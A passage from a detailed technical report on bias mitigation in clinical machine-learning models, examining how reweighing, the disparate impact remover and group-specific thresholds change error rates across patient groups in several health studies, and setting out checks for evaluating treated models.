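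The table cannot show which classifiers respond to reweighing, although the support vector machine and the random forest appear to respond less than the other two. There was hardly any imbalance for the weights to correct, since Alzheimer's disease affected 68 of the 337 women (20.2%) and 89 of the 420 men (21.2%). With these counts, all four weights lie between 0.98 and 1.03, and the log-odds should shift by less than 0.04 for either sex, so any classifier would change little. The gaps of 0.13 to 0.19 must come mainly from something other than prevalence, such as chance or differences in how the disease appears in women's records.

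The test set, 30% of the data, was also small and included only about 20 women and 27 men with Alzheimer's disease. A single patient's classification changes the TPR by 5 percentage points for women and nearly 4 for men. Reweighing narrowed the gap by 0.032 in both XGBoost and logistic regression, roughly the change that would result from detecting one more woman or missing one more man. For the untreated logistic regression, the 95% confidence interval for the EOD ran from −0.19 to 0.13, which includes every EOD in the table except the random forest's.

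The gain in balanced accuracy from the remover looks more consistent, at 1.0 to 2.9 points in all four classifiers. In a test set of this size, detecting one more person with Alzheimer's disease adds about 1.1 points, and correctly classifying one more person with mild cognitive impairment adds about 0.3. The gains are therefore equivalent to detecting one to three more people with Alzheimer's disease. The four results are also not independent, because all the classifiers used the same repaired data and, apparently, the same split.

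Neufang and colleagues also count the errors each method corrected, but not the new ones it caused. The remover corrected 24 of the support vector machine's errors. Even if all 24 people had mild cognitive impairment, those corrections alone would have raised balanced accuracy in the test set by nearly 7 points. The actual rise was 2.8 points, so the repaired model must also have made new errors.

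The support vector machine results also show how the average odds difference (AOD) can mislead. With the remover, the AOD improved from −0.079 to −0.047, although the TPR gap did not narrow. The published figures imply that the gap in false positive rate went from about −0.03 to +0.04, which partly offset the TPR gap in the average.

#### Possible reasons for the accuracy gain

The remover barely changed the gap between the shares of women's and men's cases that the models found in three of the four classifiers, and the fourth had almost no gap to begin with. This counts against one plausible clinical explanation for the remover's gain. Women often do better than men on verbal memory tests even when the disease has damaged their brains to a similar degree, so comparing each woman with other women could reveal a decline that her raw score hides. If this explained the gain, the models should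 have found a larger share of the women's cases relative to the men's.

The team used LIME, a method that estimates which features drove an individual prediction, to look for an explanation in the logistic regression. After repair, caregiving skills and shrinkage in one brain region became significant features for both sexes. This analysis covered only four people per subgroup, all of them patients whose predictions the repair had corrected, so it does not explain why accuracy rose overall.

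Oversampling may be part of the answer. Neufang and colleagues used SMOTE, which adds synthetic patients, to balance the two diagnoses in the training data. SMOTE finds similar patients by distance, and the remover changes those distances. If SMOTE ran after the repair, it would have produced different synthetic patients, which could have helped all four classifiers without narrowing the gap between the sexes. Repeating the comparison without SMOTE would test this. Another control would be to repair the features using two random groups instead of women and men. If accuracy rose just as much, the cause would be the rounding or smoothing of values, not the removal of sex differences.

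SMOTE also interferes with reweighing. Raising the share of Alzheimer's cases from 21% to 50% shifts the log-odds by about 1.3, far more than these weights do. The order of the two steps also matters, but the study does not state it. If a team computes the weights first, the synthetic patients have none. If it runs SMOTE first with sex among the features, a synthetic patient can have a value halfway between female and male, which belongs to neither group. A team that needs both balancing and reweighing could avoid these problems by using weights for both instead of creating synthetic patients.

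Some of the published figures also conflict. The untreated logistic regression has a disparate impact ratio of 0.997 and a statistical parity difference of −0.017, which cannot both be correct because together they imply that the model flagged more than 100% of men. The study also presents a change in the ratio from 1.167 to 0.823 as a reduction in disparity, but 0.823 is slightly further from equality because its inverse is 1.215, compared with the original 1.167.

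### Logistic regression and random forest on medical expenditure data

An early demonstration in the AIF360 toolkit is a better test of reweighing because the groups differed much more. It used the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS) to predict which Americans would heavily use medical care, defined as at least 10 visits or nights in hospital. The protected attribute was race, with non-Hispanic White people in one group and everyone else in the other. In the training data, the recorded rate of heavy use in the second group was 48% of the rate in the first group.

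Each model used the threshold that gave the best balanced accuracy on validation data. The table shows results for 3,166 test participants. Each difference is the other group's rate minus White people's rate.

| | Logistic regression, untreated | Logistic regression, reweighed | Random forest, untreated | Random forest, reweighed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.776 | 0.754 | 0.764 | 0.759 |
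| EOD | −0.223 | −0.004 | −0.114 | −0.061 |
| AOD | −0.206 | −0.015 | −0.139 | −0.084 |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Reweighing closed almost the entire TPR gap in the logistic regression and about half of it in the random forest. The logistic regression lost about 2 points of balanced accuracy, compared with half a point for the forest.

The difference may come from how each model used race, which was one of 138 input columns. The logistic regression had a coefficient for race that could adjust directly to the shift. The forest used its software's default setting, which considers only 11 randomly chosen columns at each split, so race was available at about 8% of splits. Because each leaf also had to contain at least 25 people, many leaves would have mixed the two groups, which weakens the effect of the weights. A team could test this explanation by letting the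 forest consider every column at each split.

The reweighed logistic regression's gap stayed narrow on later survey panels, with an EOD of 0.030 on one and −0.004 on the next, but its balanced accuracy fell to 0.731 and 0.738. The demonstration did not test the forest on those panels.

This old example uses one survey and a single split of the data. About 540 of the test participants were heavy users. If they were divided evenly between the groups, a TPR gap would have a standard error of about 0.04. The change of 0.22 in the logistic regression is well beyond that, but the change of 0.05 in the forest could be mostly chance. The label is also based on use of care, which can understate need.

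### Trees and nearest neighbours

The census results from Hastings Blow and colleagues show a similar contrast between logistic regression and random forest, with sex as the protected attribute. The effect was also strong for naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class.

| Classifier | EOD, untreated | EOD, reweighed | Balanced accuracy, untreated | Balanced accuracy, reweighed |
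|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −0.377 | 0.029 | 0.744 | 0.713 |
| Naive Bayes | −0.318 | 0.020 | 0.742 | 0.721 |
| Random forest | −0.376 | −0.077 | 0.747 | 0.727 |
| Nearest neighbours | −0.531 | −0.531 | 0.739 | 0.739 |

Hastings Blow and colleagues conclude that reweighing worked best for decision trees, but their evidence is not credible. After reweighing, the tree's balanced accuracy rose from 0.743 to a perfect 1.0 and its EOD fell to exactly 0. The tree still predicted high incomes 19.1 percentage points less often for women than for men, which is close to the difference in the actual labels. These results would occur if the team had tested a fully grown tree on its training data. *Data augmentation via diffusion model to enhance AI fairness* reports the same perfect score and mostly identical figures for data on reoffending, so it does not independently support their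 conclusion.

The reoffending results also make it less certain that reweighing caused the changes in the other classifiers. With race as the protected attribute, the nearest-neighbours EOD went from −0.113 to −0.239 after reweighing. If the model could not use the weights, as the census results suggest, something else must have changed between the two runs. A shift of that size (0.126) is large enough to account for much of the change in some other models.

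Kamiran and Calders compared decision trees with nearest neighbours more carefully, but they measured gaps in positive predictions, not in TPR. They concluded that pre-processing works better with unstable classifiers, whose predictions change easily when the training data change. To test this, they varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 19, since more neighbours make the predictions more stable. Both the remaining gap and the accuracy increased with the number of neighbours.

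However, that experiment used massaging, which changes labels. A model with one neighbour copies a single label, so changing that label changes its prediction, but weights have no effect. The finding about unstable classifiers may therefore not apply to reweighing. The results for preferential sampling, which copies and drops borderline records, do not fit a simple rule either. With seven neighbours, the gap in positive predictions on the census data fell from 17.9 to 0.1 percentage points, while the decision tree still had a gap of 3.3 points.

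A team that wants to use nearest neighbours can either resample the data or use software that supports weighted votes. Each copy of a patient created by resampling counts as a separate neighbour, so the team should choose the number of neighbours after resampling.

### Which patterns recur

Forests may often respond less to reweighing than logistic regression does, but a team cannot rely on this. Logistic regression responded strongly in the medical expenditure data and in the census data with sex as the attribute, and the forest responded less in both. In the reoffending data with race as the attribute, however, reweighing moved the forest's EOD from −0.117 to 0.198, further past zero than that of logistic regression, which went from −0.188 to 0.122.

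*Assessing machine learning for fair prediction of ADHD in school pupils* reports a complete correction in both classifiers. It compared pupils who were White and spoke English as a first language with all other pupils. Reweighing raised the disparate impact ratio from 0.60 to about 1.000 for logistic regression and from 0.149 to about 1.000 for a random forest, with AUCs of 0.880 and 0.858. Reweighing guarantees a ratio of exactly 1 for the weighted training labels, but predictions for real patients rarely come this close, so the figures may describe the weighted data. They also do not show whether the TPR gap narrowed.

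In one healthcare study covered in the review by Ahmed, reweighing reportedly raised a random forest's accuracy from 76.7% to 88.0%, while the disparate impact ratio reached only 0.52. This result needs similar caution because reweighing makes the training data less like the population, so a gain of 11 points on unweighted test patients would be surprising.

Gaps also differ between classifiers on the same patients without any bias mitigation, and this pattern is more consistent. In the Alzheimer's data, the EOD of untreated classifiers ranged from −0.036 to −0.194, although this range is uncertain because the test set was small. In the medical expenditure data, the untreated random forest had about half the gap of the logistic regression. In the colorectal surgery study that Ahmed describes, a neural network had the smallest disparities of four classifiers. Switching classifiers can therefore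 change a gap as much as pre-processing does, and a study that changes both at once cannot separate their effects.

The evidence that the disparate impact remover improves accuracy with all four classifiers comes only from the Alzheimer's data. Dang and colleagues found no general gain in accuracy in their depression models, and the remover greatly reduced accuracy in Raza's readmission study. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of sample weights faded in several kinds of neural network, on both images and text, but they did not test health data. The near-perfect correction in brain scans comes from one synthetic design.

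A much larger comparison also found that no method was best for every classifier. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 17 methods, including reweighing and the disparate impact remover, with logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests and four neural networks. The eight prediction tasks included one based on the medical expenditure survey, and each test was repeated 50 times with new data splits. Across all the methods, fairness improved significantly in 46% of scenarios and predictive performance fell significantly in 53%. The results depended on the task, the classifier, the protected attribute and the measures, and the best method came out ahead in only 30% of scenarios.

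## Which patients gain and which lose under reweighing

The comparisons so far mostly measure how much a gap narrowed, not whether one group gained or the other lost. Suppose a model finds 70% of the cases in one group and 51% in another. Finding 70% in both groups would close the gap, and so would finding 51% in both. The equal opportunity difference (EOD) would be zero either way. But with 100 cases in each group, the model would find 19 more ill patients after the first change and 19 fewer after the second.

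Reweighing raises predicted risks in groups with below-average recorded prevalence and lowers them in groups with above-average recorded prevalence. The group with more recorded illness usually starts with the higher true positive rate (TPR), so reweighing usually narrows the TPR gap partly by finding more cases in the other group and partly by missing more cases in this one.

### Simulated patients with correct labels

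This loss is hard to measure in real health records because nobody knows exactly who was ill, so Ionescu and colleagues simulated patients. In each of 3,000 repetitions, they created 10,000 people under each of six conditions. A logistic model calculated each person's risk from three features and group membership. Group A made up 20% or 50% of the people, and its prevalence was about 7%, 10% or 13.5%. Group B's prevalence was always about 10%. The team trained models on 7,000 people, with and without reweighing, and tested them on the other 3,000 at a risk threshold of 50%.

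The largest losses came when group A was a minority with the higher prevalence. In a logistic regression, reweighing raised group A's false negative rate from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. Group B's rate fell by only about 2 percentage points, from 41.0% to 38.9%. The gap therefore narrowed from 10.3 to 2.1 points, mostly because the model had become worse for group A:

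share of narrowing due to losses = rise in the better-served group's false negative rate / reduction in the gap

Here the share is 6.1 / 8.2, or about 74%.

A population of 10,000 with this make-up has about 270 cases in group A and 800 in group B. The reweighed model misses about 16 more cases in group A and about 17 fewer in group B, so the total hardly changes. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. A team that checked only accuracy and the gap would not notice the additional missed cases in group A.

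A minority with the lower prevalence also gains in the same way. When group A's prevalence was 7%, its false negative rate fell by 11.2 points, so the model found about 78 more cases per 10,000 members. The majority's false negative rate rose by 2.0 points. When the two groups had equal prevalence, reweighing changed neither group's rate by more than 0.1 points.

### Why small groups move furthest

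Reweighing moves every group towards the overall prevalence, which depends mostly on the larger group. If 20% of people are in a group with 13.5% prevalence and 80% are in a group with 10%, the overall prevalence is 10.7%. To reach it, the smaller group's prevalence has to fall by 2.8 percentage points, while the larger group's has to rise by only 0.7.

The table shows what happened in the logistic regression to whichever group had the higher prevalence.

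| Group with the higher prevalence | Shift in log-odds | Rise in false negative rate (points) | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, 13.5% against 10% | −0.26 | 6.1 | 82 |
| Half of the people, 13.5% against 10% | −0.16 | 3.6 | 48 |
| Half of the people, 10% against 7% | −0.18 | 5.3 | 53 |
| Majority, 10% against 7% | −0.07 | 2.0 | 20 |

The shift would be larger for an even smaller minority. If group A made up 5% of the people instead of 20%, its shift would be −0.32. The largest possible shift with these prevalences is −0.34, which occurs when the group is too small to affect the overall prevalence.

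How many more cases the model misses depends on more than the size of the shift. The two equal-sized groups in the table had similar shifts, but the false negative rate rose by 5.3 points in one and 3.6 in the other. Ionescu and colleagues explain that the first group had more cases close to the threshold, where a small drop in predicted risk is enough for the model to miss a case it had flagged.

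The share of the narrowing that comes from losses also depends on group size. It was 74% when the higher-prevalence group was the minority, 42% when the groups were equal in size and 15% when the higher-prevalence group was the majority. The same reduction in the EOD can therefore come mostly from finding more cases in one data set and mostly from missing more cases in another.

### The pattern across six classifiers

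When the minority group had the higher prevalence, all six classifiers missed more of its cases after reweighing. Its false negative rate rose by 3.9 percentage points in gradient boosting, 4.5 in a decision tree, 5.0 in a random forest, 5.8 in a small neural network, 6.1 in logistic regression, and 6.2 in logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients. These increases amount to 53 to 84 more missed cases per 10,000 members. When the majority group had the higher prevalence, its false negative rate rose by 1.4 to 2.3 points. Overall accuracy always changed by less than 0.1 points.

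The decision tree gave the worst result. Before reweighing, its false negative rates for the minority and the majority differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Afterwards, the minority's rate was 4.3 points higher. The majority's rate barely changed, so the tree missed about 61 more cases per 10,000 members of the minority without finding noticeably more in the majority. Reweighing had corrected for a difference in prevalence that was not causing a gap in this model's false negative rates.

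These simulations isolate one mechanism, and the effect could be quite different in size in a clinic. The labels were all correct. The three features were unrelated to group membership, so a model could tell the groups apart only from the column that recorded it. If a team removes race from the inputs, the weights can act only through proxies for race, and their effect is harder to predict. Ionescu and colleagues also used a single threshold of 50%, which is high for screening when about one person in ten has the condition.

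The simulated models also separated patients unusually well, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.93 to 0.96. Many clinical models have much lower AUCs, and when their predictions lie close to the threshold, the same shift in log-odds can change many more decisions.

### Black patients in opioid treatment

Wang and colleagues' study of opioid treatment closely resembles the simulation in which the minority group has the higher prevalence. Black patients accounted for 16% of the 366,825 treatment episodes and had a higher recorded dropout rate than White patients (60% against 53%). With these figures, reweighing by race should shift the log-odds of dropout by about −0.25 for Black patients and +0.05 for White patients.

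The published gaps and ratios are enough to estimate each group's error rates. If the gap between two rates is d and the lower rate divided by the higher is r, the higher rate is d / (1 − r). The table lists false positive rates (FPR) calculated this way. After reweighing, the gap and ratio give the two rates but not which group has which.

| Classifier | Black patients, untreated | White patients, untreated | The two groups, reweighed |
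|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 65% | 35% | 41% and 42% |
| Random forest | 54% | 28% | 32% and 36% |
| Gradient boosting | 57% | 30% | 34% and 37% |
| Neural network | 57% | 28% | 37% and 41% |

Black patients had far fewer false alarms after reweighing, while White patients had somewhat more. As in the simulation, the smaller group moved further.

The same change in the model reduces the number of Black patients it correctly identifies. Before reweighing, the gradient boosting model's TPR was about 79% for Black patients and 56% for White patients. After reweighing, the lower TPR was 98% of the higher one. White patients' FPR rose by only 4 to 7 points, so their TPR probably rose by a similar amount, which would put both groups at around 60%. On that estimate, the model would miss nearly 20 more of every 100 Black patients who went on to drop out.

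Whether Black patients gain or lose overall depends on what happens to the patients a model flags. Wang and colleagues say the uncorrected models overestimate Black patients' risk, and they warn that false alarms can lead to unnecessary monitoring and stigma. But they also intend the flags to direct appointment reminders, counselling and help with transport. If a clinic offered those services to everyone it flagged, reweighing would take some of them away from Black patients who needed them and give more to White patients at risk.

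The team also tried to predict which patients would stay in treatment for more than 180 days. In this task, the effect of reweighing by race varied much more across classifiers. The lower TPR rose from 54% to 95% of the higher one in logistic regression, but only from 55% to 75% in the random forest. Logistic regression shows the fullest correction but also some of the largest losses in the simulations, so reweighing may do less harm as well as less good in classifiers that respond weakly to the weights.

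### Two labels for postpartum depression

Studies of postpartum depression show how the choice of label can determine which patients benefit. *Comparison of Methods to Reduce Bias From Clinical Prediction Models* (Park, Hu and colleagues, 2021) used insurance claims from White and Black women on Medicaid, nearly 600,000 in all according to HealthExec's *IBM examines best methods to reduce bias around AI in healthcare*. The paper became a standard reference for reweighing in health, and several of the later studies in this report cite it.

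Before reweighing, the models found a smaller share of recorded cases among Black women than among White women. Reweighing moved the EOD from −0.19 to 0.02. Huang and colleagues report that the disparate impact ratio also rose from 0.31 to 0.79, and from 0.45 to 0.85 for a second outcome, use of mental health services. According to the study of postoperative pain, which discusses these results, balanced accuracy did not fall. These figures don't show how much the gap narrowed because the models missed more cases among White women.

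*Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* took its label from a screening questionnaire instead of a diagnosis or prescription. It covered 19,430 patients at a Los Angeles hospital that screened everyone after a live birth. About 56% of the patients were non-Hispanic White, 12% Asian American or Pacific Islander, 10% Hispanic White and 7% Black. Patients from racial and ethnic minorities had 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of screening positive.

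The untreated models (logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost) missed a smaller share of minority patients' cases than of White patients' cases. Reweighing gave White patients' positive results more weight, which moved the gap in false negative rates (minority minus White) from −18.4 to 1.8 points. The AUC, which was only 0.61 to 0.64 before reweighing, fell by 0.004 to 0.026, depending on the questionnaire and classifier.

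The study reports only the differences between groups, not each group's rate, so the 20-point change could come from both fewer misses among White patients and more among the others. The weights lower minority patients' predicted risks, and reweighing may perpetuate bias against them, according to the study. The questionnaire may also have understated their need, since earlier research found that low-income Black women reported milder symptoms than other women with equivalent diagnoses.

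Reweighing narrowed the gap in both studies, so they do not conflict about whether it works. It raised the predicted risk of Black women in the claims data, where they had fewer recorded cases, and lowered the predicted risk of minority patients in the Los Angeles data, where they had more. A hospital that switched from diagnoses to universal screening could therefore reverse which patients benefit, even if it kept the same reweighing code.

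### When low prevalence is a recording error

The case for reweighing is strongest for groups whose illness doctors often fail to record. Ionescu and colleagues themselves point out that raising such a group's predicted risk may correct an error.

In an example using their simulated prevalences, a minority makes up 20% of patients and has a true prevalence of 13.5%, but doctors record only about half of its cases, so the data show 7%. The majority's prevalence is 10%, correctly recorded. Reweighing brings both groups to the overall recorded prevalence of 9.4%. This raises the minority's log-odds by 0.32, less than half of the roughly 0.73 needed to restore its true average risk. It also lowers the majority's log-odds by 0.07, which introduces a small new error.

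One way around this is to calculate the weights with an outside estimate of prevalence. *Preparing for the bedside* tested the idea on a logistic regression for postpartum depression that an academic medical centre planned to use. In the 2019 data, which covered 8,007 deliveries, about 14% of White patients and 7% of other patients had a recorded diagnosis. The team suspected that the records reflected who received treatment. In one version of the weights, the team replaced the recorded overall prevalence with a published estimate of one in seven.

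With the recorded figure of 9.8%, the formula would lower White patients' log-odds by 0.40 and raise other patients' by 0.43. With the outside estimate of one in seven, it would raise White patients' log-odds by only 0.03 and other patients' by 0.85, so in theory no one's predicted risk would fall. Using this estimate means assuming that the true prevalence is the same in both groups.

The results at a threshold of 30% were less encouraging. The EOD is the TPR of all other patients minus that of White patients.

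| Version of the model | Sensitivity | Precision | EOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.48 | −0.056 |
| Retrained without race | 0.94 | 0.70 | −0.045 |
| Reweighed, recorded prevalence | 0.66 | 0.75 | −0.056 |
| Reweighed, one in seven | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.030 |

With the standard weights, sensitivity fell by 29 percentage points and the gap between White patients and others did not change, so both groups must have lost about equally. The reweighed model found about 230 fewer of the 788 recorded cases, but it also raised far fewer false alarms.

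Kamiran and Calders's weights leave overall prevalence unchanged, so they should not cause such a general loss. The AUC stayed at 0.96, which suggests the model still ranked patients well but gave almost everyone a lower predicted risk. Perhaps the original training had given cases extra weight, and the new weights replaced that weighting. A lower threshold might then recover most of the cases the model missed. The team put sensitivity first and chose the version retrained without race.

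The same model was also applied to a different population, a clinical research network with 37,673 deliveries, where recorded prevalence was almost the same in White and other patients. The standard weights moved the EOD from −0.068 to 0.089 and the ratio of flag rates from 0.93 to 1.35. The weights probably came from the medical centre's records, in which case they corrected for a difference that the network's patients did not have.

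### Under-diagnosed ADHD in London schools

*Assessing machine learning for fair prediction of ADHD in school pupils* relies more openly on the argument about missing diagnoses. The study linked school and mental health records for 56,258 pupils in south London, 652 of whom (1.2%) had a diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Pooled population surveys estimate that 5.3% of children have ADHD, although not every child a survey identifies needs clinical care. The team cites research showing that doctors under-diagnose ADHD in some minority ethnic groups, and treats the lower recorded rates in those groups as a disparity in care.

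Reweighing weakened the effect of first language and ethnicity in the logistic regression, as the team intended. The coefficient for speaking English as a first language fell from 0.696 to 0.183, and that for White ethnicity fell from 0.224 to 0.022. If the model coded both as yes or no, together they multiplied a pupil's odds of a predicted diagnosis by about 2.5 before reweighing and 1.2 after. The AUC on test pupils fell from 0.900 to 0.880 for logistic regression and from 0.860 to 0.858 for a random forest.

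The evidence that this helped under-diagnosed children is indirect. The study reports no TPR for either group, and a TPR based on recorded diagnoses would leave out the children the weights are supposed to help. Assessing a sample of flagged pupils from each group would show whether the higher predicted risks were justified.

The choice of groups may have harmed some of the pupils the team was concerned about. The team based the weights on a comparison between White pupils who spoke English as a first language and pupils who were neither White nor first-language English speakers. It did not explicitly reweight pupils who fitted only one of the two descriptions. These included at least 19,214 first-language English speakers from other ethnic groups, or 34% of all pupils, since 37,432 pupils spoke English as a first language and only 18,218 were White.

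English-speaking minority children lost most of the increase in predicted risk for speaking English, and they gained little from the smaller coefficient for White ethnicity. Their log-odds fell by about 0.5 compared with pupils who had another first language. An English-speaking Black child with undiagnosed ADHD could therefore have ranked lower after reweighing, even though it was meant to stop the model from overlooking minority children.

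### Treating one attribute and worsening another

*Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models* looked for this kind of side effect across seven attributes. It used the records of 14,263 patients who had orthopaedic surgery at a Florida hospital, 61% of whom had moderate or severe pain the next day. The classifier, CatBoost, is a form of gradient boosting and had an accuracy of 67% and an AUC of 0.71. Such a model could prompt doctors to offer a nerve block before surgery, so a false positive might lead to an unnecessary one.

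Before reweighing, the model's false positive rate (FPR) was about 50% for White patients and 68% for patients of other races. The ratio of their flag rates was 1.22, just inside the study's accepted range of 0.8 to 1.25. After weighting by neighbourhood deprivation, the racial difference in FPR was still outside the accepted range, and the ratio of flag rates had moved outside it too. The ratio started close to the upper limit, so the change may have been small. Weighting by race improved fairness by race. Dang and colleagues also found side effects on untreated attributes in their depression comparisons, with no uniform trend.

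The change was larger for language. Only 229 patients (1.6%) did not speak English. The untreated model found about 82% of severe or moderate pain among English speakers and 75% among non-English speakers, a ratio of 0.91, which the team counted as fair. After they weighted by language, the ratio rose to 1.35.

A TPR cannot exceed 100%, so a ratio of 1.35 means the English speakers' TPR was at most 74%. After the correction, the model must therefore have missed at least 8 more of every 100 English speakers with significant pain, or nearly 700 of the 14,034 English speakers in the data set. At best, it found 30 more patients among the 229 people who did not speak English, the group the correction was meant to help.

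Kamiran and Calders's formula could hardly have produced this result. Recorded rates of significant pain were 61% among English speakers and 52% among the others, so the formula would have given English speakers weights of 0.998 and 1.004, which are too close to 1 to cause an 8-point loss. The shift in log-odds should also have raised both the TPR and the FPR of the smaller group, but the ratio of its FPR to that of English speakers fell from 0.84 to 0.29.

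The paper describes the weights in one place as depending on each combination of attribute and outcome, as in standard reweighing, and in another as depending on the number of patients in each group. If the team weighted the two language groups to count equally, each patient who did not speak English would have counted as much as 61 English speakers. That would explain why the model fitted the small group so closely and did worse for everyone else. The result is a good reason to be wary of extreme weights, but it is weak evidence about standard reweighing.

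The pain study did not reweigh by pairs of attributes because combining two attributes with the outcome would have created too many groups to analyse. The opioid data were large enough to examine some combinations. Wang and colleagues found that reweighing generally narrowed the gradient boosting model's differences in FPR across combinations of race with age and race with ethnicity, so side effects like those in Florida are not inevitable.

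## Checking the treated model and choosing a method

Reweighing or repair can help one group while harming another, or widen a gap that nobody was measuring. To detect this, a team needs to compare how many cases the treated model and an untreated one find and miss in each group.

### The checks in order

1. Split the patients into training, validation and test sets before doing anything else, and keep all of a person's records in the same set.
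2. Train the untreated model and choose its threshold on the validation set.
3. Compute the weights or repair tables from the training set only. Train the treated model with the same features, classifier and settings, and choose its threshold by the same rule.
4. Test both models on real patients at their real frequencies, with no weights, copied records or changed labels. For the disparate impact remover, convert the test patients' values with the saved tables.
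5. Report each group's true positive rate (TPR), false positive rate (FPR) and calibration for both models, with the counts behind them.
6. Repeat the procedure with new splits and random seeds, and compute intervals for the changes.
7. Repeat the comparison for attributes the method did not target and for combined groups, such as older women.
8. Run the chosen model on live data without showing clinicians its predictions.

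To check calibration, a team can compare each group's average predicted risk with the share of the group that has the condition. It should then do the same within bands of predicted risk, such as all men with a prediction between 25% and 35%, because the overall average can look right even when the model overstates some men's risk and understates others'.

If a team checks 20 groups in step 7 and nothing has really changed, about one of the 95% intervals will still exclude zero. The team should therefore decide in advance which losses would rule out a method, for example a fall of more than five points in any group's TPR. For very small groups, "found 6 of 9 cases" is more informative than a percentage.

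Published studies rarely include step 8. None of the 35 studies reviewed in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* tested its method in a real clinical setting. The review describes a process at Duke Health in which a model first runs silently on live data. A small group of clinicians then uses it, and the hospital compares the results with existing practice before wider use.

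### Paired intervals and repeated splits

Both models are tested on the same patients, so the informative cases are those that only one model detects. The first hypothetical depression model detected 150 of 200 cases in women and 60 of 100 in men. Suppose a reweighed version detects 144 in women and 70 in men.

| | Women's cases | Men's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both models find | 140 | 56 |
| Only the reweighed model finds | 4 | 14 |
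| Only the untreated model finds | 10 | 4 |
| Neither finds | 46 | 26 |

If b is the number of cases that only the treated model finds, c the number that only the untreated model finds and n the total number of cases, then

change in TPR = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The men's TPR rises by 0.10, with a standard error of 0.041, and the women's falls by 0.03, with a standard error of 0.019. The gap therefore narrows by 0.13, from 0.15 to 0.02, with a 95% interval for the change from 0.04 to 0.22. Treating the two models' results as coming from separate sets of patients would give an interval from −0.03 to 0.29, and the team might wrongly conclude that the improvement could be due to chance.

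This interval accounts only for chance in which patients ended up in the test set. A different training set could also produce a different model. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment*, ran tenfold cross-validation on German credit data with 10,000 different divisions of the same people. The TPR gap between age groups varied more across divisions than accuracy did. A single division can therefore estimate accuracy fairly reliably but the gap poorly.

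Repeating the split helps, but the results are not independent because the training sets overlap. Suppose a team makes 20 random splits, each with 80% of patients for training and 20% for testing. The gap narrows by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06 across splits. A standard error of 0.06/√20 gives an interval from about 0.02 to 0.08. A common correction for the overlap uses 0.06 × √(1/20 + 20/80) instead, which widens the interval to about −0.01 to 0.11.

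For cross-validation with K folds, Barrainkua and colleagues add up the counts from all the folds and divide the total by 1 + (K − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the folds' results. With ten folds and the usual approximation of ρ = 1/K, 100 cases count as about 53. They point out that this approximation treats every method as equally stable, and propose estimating ρ separately for each method.

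They also suggest comparing two methods on performance and fairness together. The team first decides which differences are too small to matter, such as 0.01 in balanced accuracy and 0.03 in the TPR gap. It then simulates many plausible sets of results from the observed counts and reports how often one method is better on both measures, how often the two are practically equal, and how often each is better on one measure. This is more useful than two separate significance tests because a clinic has to accept both results at once.

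### Signs of failure

The numbers in this table are invented or come from the earlier worked examples.

| Failure | How it appears |
|---|---|
| The gap closes because the model misses more cases in one group | Women's TPR falls from 75% to 62%, while men's rises from 60% to 61% |
| Predicted risks no longer match observed ones | Of the men with a predicted risk of about 30%, 30% have depression under the untreated model but only 20% under the treated one |
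| The gain depends on the seed | The gap narrows by 0.09 in the first run, then changes by 0.01, −0.04, 0.06 and −0.02 in the next four (positive means narrower) |
| Training values were repaired but new patients' values were not | The model flags 11% of each sex in testing, then 31% of women and 2% of men in the clinic |
| The test patients kept their training weights | The model appears to flag 11.7% of each sex, but without the weights it flags 13.7% of women and 8.5% of men |

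In the first row, the treated model has a near-ideal equal opportunity difference of −0.01, but it misses 26 more women than the untreated model did and finds only one more man. These changes are out of 200 cases in women and 100 in men. As the simulations of reweighing showed, overall accuracy may barely change when this happens, so the problem is visible only in the counts by group.

A team that stops after a good first run can easily miss that the result depends on the seed. The five runs in the table narrow the gap by only 0.02 on average. To choose among seeds, the team should use the validation set and then test the chosen model once.

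The flag rate is a good early warning in the clinic because a team can measure it without waiting for diagnoses. A sudden change in one group's rate can mean that the software is skipping the repair, that a laboratory has changed its equipment or that different patients are coming in. To tell these apart, the team can run a few test patients through the live system and check whether their predictions match those from the evaluation.

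### A separate threshold for each group

Reweighing and the disparate impact remover affect TPR only indirectly, while group-specific thresholds target it directly. To find 75% of men's cases, a team looks at the men with depression in the validation set and chooses a threshold for men that three-quarters of their predicted risks meet or exceed. The model and its predicted risks stay the same.

Dang and colleagues' method usually leaves a small gap between groups because it raises only the disadvantaged groups' sensitivity, and only to the overall level. In the first invented model, the men's sensitivity would rise from 60% to 70% while the women's stayed at 75%. They set the thresholds on the training data, but a separate validation set is safer because an overfitted model has higher sensitivity on its training cases than on new ones.

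The threshold is unreliable for small groups, as Dang and colleagues acknowledge. If a team sets it to catch 15 of a group's 20 validation cases, it could plausibly catch anywhere from 51% to 88% of future cases.

Lower thresholds also cause more false alarms. In the earlier example with three levels of predicted risk, a threshold of 50% found 60% of women's cases and 30% of men's. Lowering the men's threshold to 20% would find 70 of their 100 cases, but false alarms among men would rise from 20 to 180. Dang and colleagues accept this trade-off in primary care. For secondary care they prefer reweighing or the disparate impact remover. In their data, these methods also reduced false alarms in the better-served group, although reweighing often misses more of that group's cases.

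The main ethical objection is that two patients with the same risk receive different care. In this example, the clinic would follow up a man with a 20% risk of depression but not a woman with the same risk. Of the 300 women at that risk, 60 are ill, so following them up would find one case for every five women, the same yield as among the newly flagged men.

That objection also applies to reweighing, which can flag the same patients as two thresholds would. The unequal treatment is just harder to see with reweighing, whereas explicit thresholds give doctors and patients a rule they can argue about.

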